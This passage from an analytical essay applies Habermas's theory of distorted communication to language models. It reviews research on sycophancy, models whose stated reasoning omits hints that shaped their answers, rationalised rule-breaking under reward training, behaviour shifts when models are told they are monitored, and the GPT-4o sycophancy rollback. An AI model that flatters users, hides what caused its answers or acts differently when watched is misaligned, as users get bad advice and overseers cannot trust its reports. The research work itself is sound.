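Developers often replace human raters with a language model that grades answers according to a written rubric. A rubric can have effects its writer did not intend. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write rubrics for 20 desirable qualities such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate" users' views, and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

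They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on these rubrics, and other copies on rubrics for the opposite qualities. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The difference is small, but it appeared in all 20 pairs and grew throughout training. The researchers had picked these 20 qualities because they seemed likely to cause the problem. When they picked 20 others at random, the effect went in both directions. So the experiment shows how a well-meant target can produce sycophancy, but not how often it does. A developer can also give users' immediate reactions too much weight, as OpenAI did in an update to GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025.

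Another decision is what to tell the model about the user. Many assistants now store a profile of the user and put it before each question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages in which invented users made claims that a model might wrongly endorse. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points and by 7 on average, whereas a profile of somebody else made little difference. Without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models, so training does not inevitably produce heavy sycophancy. The models also wrongly agreed with 34% of messages whose writers seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% of those whose writers seemed open to it. The users and profiles were synthetic, so these rates do not estimate how often models wrongly agree in real conversations.

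### What agreeable answers do to people

The patient who is told that he knows his body best may ignore the reply. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models side with people who ask for personal advice and how this affects them.

The researchers tested 11 models already in public use, so the bias they found came from the models' makers and training, not from an experimenter. On average, the models endorsed users' actions or plans 49% more often than human advisers did. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers used only posts where other members had judged the author to be in the wrong. Among the answers that clearly took a side, 51% favored the author. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements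 about harmful acts, including deception and forgery.

The three experiments that followed involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the offender in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight turns. The researchers deliberately made this model sycophantic for some participants and critical for others, but the sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

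| Change on a 7-point scale after endorsement, compared with criticism | Imagined quarrel | Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as AI or human | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, as one would expect, since they already had a view of them. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

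Participants rated the endorsing replies as better, trusted their source more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. So people would prefer the same replies that made them less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues think that training on users' satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement. Their experiments did not test the effect of training, but they did measure ratings, which are the first step of the calculation above.

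In the experiment with labels, participants read the same reply, attributed to either an AI or a person. They trusted it less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no difference to their judgement either. Many participants described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the more objective they thought their adviser was, the more its endorsement affected them.

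The main weakness is the lack of a neutral condition. Participants got either approval or disapproval, so part of the gap may come from criticism making one group more contrite. The researchers report that people tended to read neutral replies as tacit approval, which is a reason to leave them out but also makes the effect of flattery alone hard to isolate. The experiments also measured only intentions after a single exchange, not whether participants later made up with the people they had quarrelled with.

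### Slants that experimenters planted

To measure how slanted answers affect people, researchers need to control the slant, so they usually tell the model which side to take. These experiments can show that slanted answers influence users, but not that a slant arises without anyone planning it.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

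*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and several members of the same team have since run with 2,582 people. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. As they typed, some of them saw suggestions of about 24 words, all in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. The effect held even for the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so information alone does not explain the effect.

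In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, so the researchers could measure how much each person's views changed. Again, those with the slanted assistant moved towards its side, and those without it did not move.

According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of participants found the assistant's suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had affected their thinking. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but the opinions of both groups shifted as much as those of people who were not told. Nobody knows yet how long the shift lasts or exactly what causes it. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have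 written, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily.

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants using such an assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already selected the ideas they saw. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, and it used an openly opinionated assistant. Still, Habermas's test of whether people accept something for reasons has trouble detecting this kind of influence. A writer may have good reasons for each suggestion she accepts and be willing to defend them. But she is also steered by the suggestions that never appeared, and she cannot discover these by examining her reasons for accepting the others.

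Warnings can work in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports medical experiments in which an AI gave participants recommendations, some of them wrong. Participants who were told how often the AI erred, instead of how often it was right, were less likely to follow wrong recommendations and to adopt the AI's bias. The task may explain the difference. Someone who expects errors in a diagnosis knows what to look for, but an argument for standardised tests can be sound and still be part of a one-sided selection.

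Talking with an assistant can have effects similar to writing with one. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, each talk to a version of GPT-3.5-turbo that the researchers had secretly given a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. In one task, participants gave their opinions on little-known political topics before and after the conversation. In the other, they played a city mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, showed the model their plan and then revised it.

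People generally moved towards the model's slant, even when it went against their own party. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. The conversations were short, averaging about five messages. The slanted models used much the same rhetorical techniques as the neutral one but brought up different aspects of the question, such as security in one case and equality in the other. Of the people who talked to a slanted model, 54% recognised the bias, and they shifted about as much as those who didn't. That comparison is weak because the groups were small and people weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias.

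The most relevant result for unplanned steering came from the neutral model, which the researchers had given no slant. On topics that liberals usually support, it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. This could be a bias that GPT-3.5-turbo acquired in training. But one of the topics was the Lacey Act, a law against trade in illegally taken wildlife, and many people may approve of such a law as soon as they learn what it does. No group in the experiment learned about the topics from another source, so the results don't show whether the shift came from bias or from good information.

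### Answers that sound understanding

Preference training may shape a model's manner as well as the views it expresses. Dönmez and Falenska (2025) study this in *I understand your perspective*, using concepts from Habermas. They collected 13,504 social and political posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite others to argue against it and publicly credit any comment that changes their mind. GPT-3.5-turbo and two smaller models, from Meta and Mistral, wrote counter-arguments to these posts. The researchers then used automatic classifiers to look for nine social signals, including conveying knowledge, offering support and expressing trust, in the models' texts and in the human comments.

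Almost every text by a model expressed trust in the person it addressed, often with an opening such as "I understand your perspective". Trust was the second rarest signal in the human comments that had changed someone's mind. Those comments differed from unsuccessful ones by more often conveying knowledge or pointing to something the two people had in common, and the models did both less often.

The models' arguments nevertheless did well with readers. For each of 100 posts, three raters compared a successful human comment with one by GPT-3.5-turbo, and in 83% of cases the majority thought the model's text was more likely to change the poster's mind. The raters were guessing what would persuade someone else, and the posters never saw the models' texts. The preference was about as strong when both texts expressed trust as when the human comment relied on knowledge, so the result does not show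 that the raters preferred the model's texts because they expressed trust.

Dönmez and Falenska conclude that training on human preferences tunes models to imitate the moves people use to build understanding. This is an inference, because they did not compare any model before and after such training. It is plausible, since a slight preference among raters for answers that begin by acknowledging the other person could make an occasional courtesy nearly universal. But the sample conversations that developers write for their models could have the same effect, as could the researchers' instruction to change the poster's view.

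The classifiers also detect only wording. Dönmez and Falenska use the term "illocutionary intent", but a phrase can have the form of an assurance without anyone meaning it. In Habermas's account, a speaker who says "I understand your perspective" claims to be sincere, and can justify that claim only through consistent behaviour. The three models gave this kind of assurance to nearly every poster, regardless of the post's content.

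## Can a model be mistaken about what its own words are doing?

Suppose a person told every stranger "I understand your perspective", whatever the stranger had written. She would be either insincere or mistaken about herself. Unconscious distortion requires that the speaker mistake her own strategic talk for an honest attempt at understanding. This condition is the hardest of the four to apply to a language model, partly because philosophers disagree about what self-deception requires even in humans.

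### Two accounts of self-deception

Self-deception is puzzling if we treat it as ordinary deception with one person in both roles. A car dealer who hides faulty brakes believes they are faulty, gets the buyer to believe they are sound, and does so on purpose. Someone who did this to herself would have to hold both beliefs at once and carry out a plan that fails as soon as she notices it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* sorts the responses into two groups. Intentionalists keep the comparison with ordinary deception and divide the mind, so that the deceiving part stays hidden from the deceived part. Revisionists deny that typical self-deception is intentional.

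Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013) describes a businesswoman who maintains that things are picking up, and even takes out a loan, although her firm shows signs of failing. Calling her self-deceived, rather than just wrong or badly informed, implies that at some level she is aware of information that would lead her to the correct belief, but a motive pushes her to believe otherwise.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson explained such cases by proposing that the mind can be divided. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, he distinguished believing two contradictory things from believing a contradiction. The businesswoman can believe that the firm will fail and also believe that it will recover if she keeps the two beliefs apart, but she can't believe that it will both fail and recover. Davidson calls such a mind "not wholly integrated", but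 he denies that it contains a second agent.

Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, explains self-deception without requiring contradictory beliefs or an intention to deceive oneself. The businesswoman wants her firm to survive, so she reads a good month as a trend and a bad month as an accident. Mele gives four conditions that together suffice for self-deception: her belief is false, her wishes bias how she treats the relevant evidence, this bias causes the belief, and the evidence she has favours the opposite belief. He does not think the last condition is always necessary. If her wishes kept her from collecting the bad news, the evidence she has may support her belief, and she can still be self-deceived. Gross's doctors fit this looser version, since their interest had already influenced which articles they read.

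Davidson's account, applied to a language model, requires two conflicting items and something that keeps them apart. For example, part of the computation would have to represent that an answer follows the user's wishes, while the model describes the same answer as following the evidence. Researchers can look for such a conflict by recording the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text, and comparing them with what the model writes.

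Mele's account doesn't require the second item, but it does require a wish. Preference training rewards some answers over others, but it doesn't follow that the trained model wants anything. Natural selection favoured moths that matched the bark they rested on, and no moth had to want to match. To meet Mele's conditions, something that works like a wish would have to be active during the conversation and bias how the model treats evidence about its own conduct.

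*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) comes close to showing such a bias. The researchers used reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models that write out their reasoning, rewarding behaviour that conflicted with principles in the models' instructions. As training went on, the models followed the principles less, and their reasoning increasingly misread the principles or played them down, much as the businesswoman does with a bad month. But reward can strengthen a habit of writing such justifications as directly as it strengthens the behaviour, in which case no wish is needed to explain them.

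### Reasons that leave out the cause

If models deceive themselves, the reasons they give for an answer should differ from what caused it. *AI Deception* (2023), an early survey, suggested that self-deception "may have begun to emerge" in such cases. It drew on work by Turpin and colleagues, who showed models a series of multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always (a). The models then leaned towards (a) on a new question and gave convoluted arguments that it was correct, without mentioning the pattern.

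Since then, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write out long working before they answer, which ought to make the causes of their answers easier to see. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put hints into exam questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity can't explain the omissions.

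Young ran a larger version with 12 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint only reordered the options and rarely changed the answer. With the other five, models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the written reasoning in those cases openly relied on the hint. It did in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Model size predicted this rate poorly.

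| What the hint tells the model | Openly relies on the hint, by the judge model | Acknowledges the hint, by keyword search and a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
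| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas the judge model had to decide whether the reasoning depended on his opinion. The two figures could come from reasoning in which the model mentions the professor, says it will check independently and then argues its way to his answer. That would resemble the cases of the businesswoman and the doctors, because the influence is visible but the speaker still presents the conclusion as their own. But this dependence is hard to judge, and Young reports that different methods of classifying the same professor cases agreed little better than chance.

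Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the one Chen and colleagues found. As possible reasons, he suggests that his hints were blunter, that the model may have changed, and that his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly. These percentages depend heavily on the test, so they don't measure a fixed rate of honesty. The ordering of the hints may be more informative. Models acknowledged hints that appeal to authority or consistency less often than hints that involve breaking rules, and a user's opinion influences a model much more like a professor's opinion does than like a stolen answer key does.

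Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, this time by keywords alone. On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. Part of this gap has a simpler explanation, since the prompt told each model to select exactly one answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the working. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), sets out to measure whether the hint is almost always left out of the answer rather than the reasoning.

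Even if Young is right about suppression, suppression isn't evidence of unconscious distortion. Someone who writes in her notes that the professor's opinion decided the matter, and then presents the conclusion as her own, is not deceiving herself. If she belongs anywhere in Habermas's classification, it is under manipulation. The possible cases of self-deception are those where the model's reasoning also leaves out the influence, which make up between an eighth and three-tenths of Young's cases, depending on how they are counted.

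The cause of an answer can also be a sentence in the model's own reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting text into that reasoning that told the model to leave out an obvious item, such as Einstein, and gave a reason. Some reasons were extreme (a hatred of humans) and others mild (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name). The inserted text affected the models' answers, but the models didn't disclose this. A model that fails to disclose such a reason isn't necessarily hiding it, because it generates its explanation separately and may not draw on whatever produced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer early and go on generating reasoning anyway.

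### What models can report about themselves

Models get some things right about themselves, so they may have some access to their own workings, even though the evidence so far might suggest they have none. Their false explanations may therefore be more than guesses.

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to show particular tendencies, such as making risky decisions, and the models could describe these tendencies when asked, as *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) recounts. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced the same ability with a tiny add-on to a model's weights. Adding one fixed pattern to the activations reproduced nearly all of the add-on's effect on behaviour. The self-descriptions were specific to each trained task, so a model that describes its risk-taking correctly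 may not be able to describe its other habits accurately.

These results may only show that training a model towards risky choices makes everything connected with risk more probable, including the phrase "I take risks". The same shift would then produce both the behaviour and the description. The description would be true and useful even though the model had not examined its own conduct.

To rule out lucky or borrowed self-descriptions, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed what was going on inside Anthropic's Claude models and checked whether their reports changed with it. The procedure had three steps:

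1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it processed a request to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. What remained was a pattern that stood for the concept.
2. He told the model that experimenters might inject "thoughts" into its processing, and added the pattern to its activations.
3. He asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

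Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at the right layer (one stage in the network's processing) and the right strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported one. Opus 4.1 gave its correct reports before it had written anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own words. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection.

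One failure looks very much like Habermas's inconsistent speaker. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The model denied detecting the thought in the same reply that showed its effect. But the resemblance is superficial, since nothing suggests that the model had any reason to avoid the topic of oceans.

In another experiment, Lindsey wrote "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and the model afterwards called the word an accident. When he repeated the trial but injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal state, which is a kind of self-knowledge, but the account was false because Lindsey had written the word.

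Researchers disagree about how far such abilities go. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* concludes that the ability doesn't depend on content, so a model may detect that something is off without reliably identifying what. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that models can't dependably tell a change in their internal states from an odd input, so what looks like introspection may be a matter of detecting anomalies in general. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the evidence mixed and cites a negative result by Song and colleagues, who compared models' stated judgements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

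### Repressed or never put into words?

A model can thus give a false account of itself even when its activations contain the information needed for a true one. For Habermas, though, how the false account came about matters. An analyst can help the angry boy recover the words "I'm angry with you" because he once had them. A person who has never noticed her regional accent has repressed nothing, and she can learn about it from a recording.

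The best candidate for repression in a model is its habit of denying that it has inner states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated Lindsey's test on open-weight models. Preference training teaches many models to refuse certain requests, and the researchers suspected that it also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the activation pattern that produces refusals in Gemma3-27B, a Google model, detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also found parts of the network that promote the answer "No" by default and other parts that can switch them off when a concept is injected.

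A trained tendency to hold back a true report resembles a censor, but there was no earlier stage at which the model could have truthfully reported what it later denied. Before preference training, the model reported injected concepts in about 40% of trials with an injection and in 42.3% of trials without one, so its reports carried no information about whether a concept had been injected. In OLMo, another family of models, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, the ability to report injections accurately first appeared with a form of preference training.

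In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found something that looks like suppression within a single answer. They injected a concept while a version of Alibaba's Qwen model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model whether an injection had taken place. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so from the replies alone, the model seemed to have noticed nothing. The researchers also worked out what the model would answer if it stopped at each layer. After an injection, the layers shortly before the end leaned strongly towards "yes", but the final two or three layers reversed most of this.

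A document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. On a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the same document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. With no document, the Qwen model did fairly well (68%) when asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed salient. The wording of a question strongly affects what a model reports, so a trained default answer is at least as likely an explanation as a hidden thought that, like a patient's, needed the right interpretation before it could be expressed.

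In the newest of these studies, a model's activations contained information long before the model could report it. For *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo models nine numbered sentences, disturbed the activations for one of them and asked the model which one. They also trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to identify the sentence from the activations. Early in the training of the 32-billion-parameter model, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of basic training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The model had learned to report the information, and at no stage did it lose an ability to express it. The probe also beat chance on a network with random, untrained weights, so being able to read a state from a model's activations does not show that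 the model "knows" it in any useful sense.

When raters slightly prefer reassuring answers, training adjusts the model's weights without telling the model that raters preferred reassurance. If the model later tells a patient that he knows his body best and calls this a balanced view, its account leaves out the cause, much as a speaker may not notice her own accent. The user's apparent wishes are a partial exception to this lack of information, because the model can infer them from the conversation. Models wrongly agreed more often with people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, so their computation must respond to that unwillingness. This influence would count as repressed only if an earlier version of the model mentioned it when asked, and later training removed the mention but left the influence in place.

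A model could lose the ability to state the cause of a bias if developers penalised it for writing "the user wants me to agree" without penalising the agreement, much as the boy's father punished the words but did not address the anger. But the experiments described here did not start with a model that had this ability and follow it until the ability was gone. They show either that the ability was absent or that training installed a default denial together with the ability to report.

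### Does a model have an attitude to be wrong about?

So far the question has been whether a model's account of itself matches how it works. Habermas's category of unconscious deception is narrower. It concerns a speaker's mistake about her own attitude towards the hearer, and some philosophers think a model has no such attitude. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) argues this from Habermas's own premises in two steps.

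The first concerns what a speaker needs to raise a validity claim. A claim to truth depends on a relation to the world, a claim to rightness on social relations with others, and a claim to sincerity on the speaker's own states, which conduct can confirm. People acquire these relations by living among other people. A model's sentences come from the statistics of texts written by people who had these relations, so Monti attributes to the model a communicative "performance" without full competence.

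The second step concerns agency. A communicative agent can reconsider what she is doing in the light of reasons and change course. A model can correct a mistake or adopt another tone, but according to Monti it can't question or revise the guidelines its developers impose. If they ban a word, the chatbot can neither use the word nor contest the ban and get the rule changed. (In Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, he had described models as authors whose competence derives from other people's. The newer paper calls them "linguistic machines" and goes on to argue that their spread could become a form of domination.)

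The example of the banned word is weaker than the argument it illustrates. A model can argue well against a ban if a user asks it to. It can't change the rule, but many employees can't change company policy either. Monti's stronger point is that the model's argument wouldn't rest on any experience or commitment of its own. If he is right, a model can't deceive itself in Habermas's sense, because Habermas's patient has a capacity for reflection that something blocks, and Monti's linguistic machine has no such capacity. The introspection experiments don't refute him, because reporting an injected pattern accurately falls far short of reconsidering one's stance towards a hearer.

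Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, try to keep Habermas's vocabulary without settling what goes on inside a model. They propose "functional strategic action", meaning behaviour that has the structure of strategic action because it adapts to how others will receive it, whether or not an intention lies behind it. To support the idea, they ran 100 debates on whether AI is conscious, each with four copies of GPT-5.2 exchanging messages over ten rounds. The five sets of 20 debates differed only in a notice about who was watching.

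Their main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. They recorded how much it rose between the first and last rounds:

| What the notice told the debaters | Average rise in the ratio |
|---|---|
| University researchers were monitoring and evaluating them | 24.9% |
| Somebody was monitoring and evaluating them | 24.2% |
| An automated AI system was monitoring and evaluating them | 22.2% |
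| Nobody was monitoring them | 20.6% |
| Researchers were the audience but were not monitoring them | 17.7% |

The differences were in the direction the researchers expected, and a test across all five groups was significant (p = .031). But after correction for multiple comparisons, the only reliable difference was between monitoring by university researchers and an audience of researchers who were not monitoring. The most important comparison, between monitored and unmonitored debates, was not significant. Neither was the one behind their claim that human observers affect a model more than automated ones.

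In the replication, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo compare two independent runs of four of the conditions, and for three of the four the averages agree to the first decimal place. Given how much individual debates varied, one would expect two runs of 20 debates to differ by a point or two, so agreement this close is hard to reconcile with independent runs.

Even if the effect is real, it would show only that a model's style depends on its instructions about the audience. Honest speakers also adjust their style. A doctor uses different words with a colleague than with a patient because she wants each of them to understand her. The theory of "audience design" that Covas and Hidalgo Toledo borrow from the linguist Allan Bell explains such shifts without any strategy. They report that the debaters took the same philosophical positions in every condition and only presented them differently. Strategic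 action requires a goal that the speaker would pursue even against the reasons, and such a goal can't be identified by counting words. A change of position to suit the observer would have been better evidence, so agreement with a user's mistakes is a more promising basis for functional strategic action than anything in these debates. But even that agreement would support only the condition of success orientation. Unconscious deception also requires a speaker who misjudges her own inner states, and functional strategic action is defined without reference to inner states.

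One can treat "the model deceives itself" as only a convenient description. Fenoglio (2026) supports this reading in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that the human side of a conversation with a model carries all the norms: people decide whether an answer is correct and take responsibility for relying on it. He accepts that internal states cause some self-reports. But he argues that a report becomes a commitment only if others can challenge it and hold the speaker to it, and that a model does not stand in that relation to anyone. He therefore regards talk of a model's inner life as a projection from the human side. He acknowledges that no behaviour could count against this view, however capable the model, because the criterion is a position in a social practice. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. Readers who think evidence about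 models should be able to settle the question will find this unsatisfying.

The term "self-deception" is useful as a warning that a model's fluent assurance of impartiality is not evidence of impartiality, just as Gross's doctors were no guide to their own prescribing. But "the model gave an inaccurate account of itself" conveys the same warning without implying that the model has a motive for getting itself wrong and that part of it is in some way aware of the truth. The evidence for such a motive is thin. The evidence for hidden information comes mostly from concepts that experimenters injected, and hardly at all from the biases that affect users.

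## If the model is not the deceived party, who is?

Habermas's definition requires at least one party to be self-deceived, but that party need not be the model. Besides the user, a conversation with a chatbot involves the company that chose the training signals and the society that wrote the training texts. Any of them might be pursuing a result while believing that they are only exchanging information and reasons.

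But the candidate must be mistaken about its own conduct. Everyone a manipulator deceives has a false belief about the conversation. If that were enough, every manipulation would also be systematically distorted communication, and the two lowest branches of Habermas's tree would merge.

An episode at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a good test case for all three candidates. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and journalists later interviewed its staff.

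### An update that pleased too much

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing a new version of it on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering people, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the problem to "too much" focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May, added that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

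OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the developers decide how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of the user and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

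The arithmetic of preference training shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the primary signal puts the correction 0.3 ahead of the reassuring answer, and user feedback puts the reassuring answer 0.5 ahead. The original model gives the two equally often, and the penalty weight is 0.1, as before. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them:

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user feedback | Combined gap in favour of reassurance | Reassuring answers per 100 |
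|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −0.30 | 5 |
| 80% | 20% | −0.14 | 20 |
| 60% | 40% | +0.02 | 55 |
| 50% | 50% | +0.10 | 73 |

Somewhere between the second row and the third, the model goes from mostly correcting people to mostly reassuring them.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The model generally did well on fixed sets of questions, and users liked it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before its release said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests that decided on a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. The company released the update because users had reacted well, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

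### The user

The patient who asked a model to confirm that stopping his tablets was sensible may really want to know. But he may instead want permission, and in that case he is the one acting strategically, because he will rephrase the question until the model says yes. His message has the form of a request for advice, and he believes it is one. His dislike of tablets will persist. This patient meets all four conditions, whatever the model is. He would meet them even if the model told him to go back to his tablets, because the distortion is in his asking, and a sycophantic model only makes it succeed.

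If a patient wants to know the truth and believes a bad answer, someone has misinformed him, but he has not deceived himself. In a single exchange he would look the same as a patient who deceives himself. To tell them apart, one would have to see how each responds to an unwelcome answer.

The experiments on sycophancy do not quite show that users deceive themselves. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated endorsing replies about 9% higher in quality than critical ones. They link this to earlier research in which people judged an algorithm fairer when its decision went their way. Participants seem to have favored what they wanted to hear, but each received only one kind of reply, so nobody had a contrary answer to explain away. A better experiment would give people both replies and the chance to ask again.

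Users of GPT-4o responded to it in different ways. Those in the A/B test preferred the flattering version and were also more likely to come back to it daily, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Yet once everybody had it, the most vocal users hated it. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated people less, and some users felt they had lost a friend. Users who say this know what they miss. If they wanted warmth and knew it, they were not deceiving themselves about wanting advice.

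Self-deception is a poor description of the worst cases too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The chatbot told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. Mental health professionals told the reporters that constant validation is most dangerous for people prone to delusions, perhaps 5–15% of the population. People who deceive themselves protect a comfortable belief from the evidence because they want it to be true, which does not describe a delusion. The recruiter may simply have trusted a source that hundreds of millions of people trust.

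Flattery that both sides keep up resembles the pseudo-consensus of Habermas's family studies. In those families, however, everyone has something to lose by speaking, and the silence lasts because each member keeps it. A model has no place in a family to lose by disagreeing. The two sides are visible only across the whole training cycle, in which users give a thumbs-up to agreeable answers, the company trains on those ratings, and later users get more agreement. The users who gave the ratings may never see the result. This loop fits Monti's 2024 position that the people who develop, use and spread these systems share responsibility for checking the systems' claims. It fits the idea of a self-deceived user less well, since most people who rate answers don't know they are taking part in such a process.

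### The developer

A company can act through a conversation in which it is not present, as a bank acts through a form letter that nobody at the bank has read that day. The words that look like advice are then the model's, and the orientation towards a result would have to be the company's.

OpenAI did pursue a result. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot, and that this was controversial among staff. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. From Habermas's point of view, a return rate has the same defect as a thumbs-up. It records that the user said yes but not the user's reasons, and only those reasons could distinguish an agreement from an effect.

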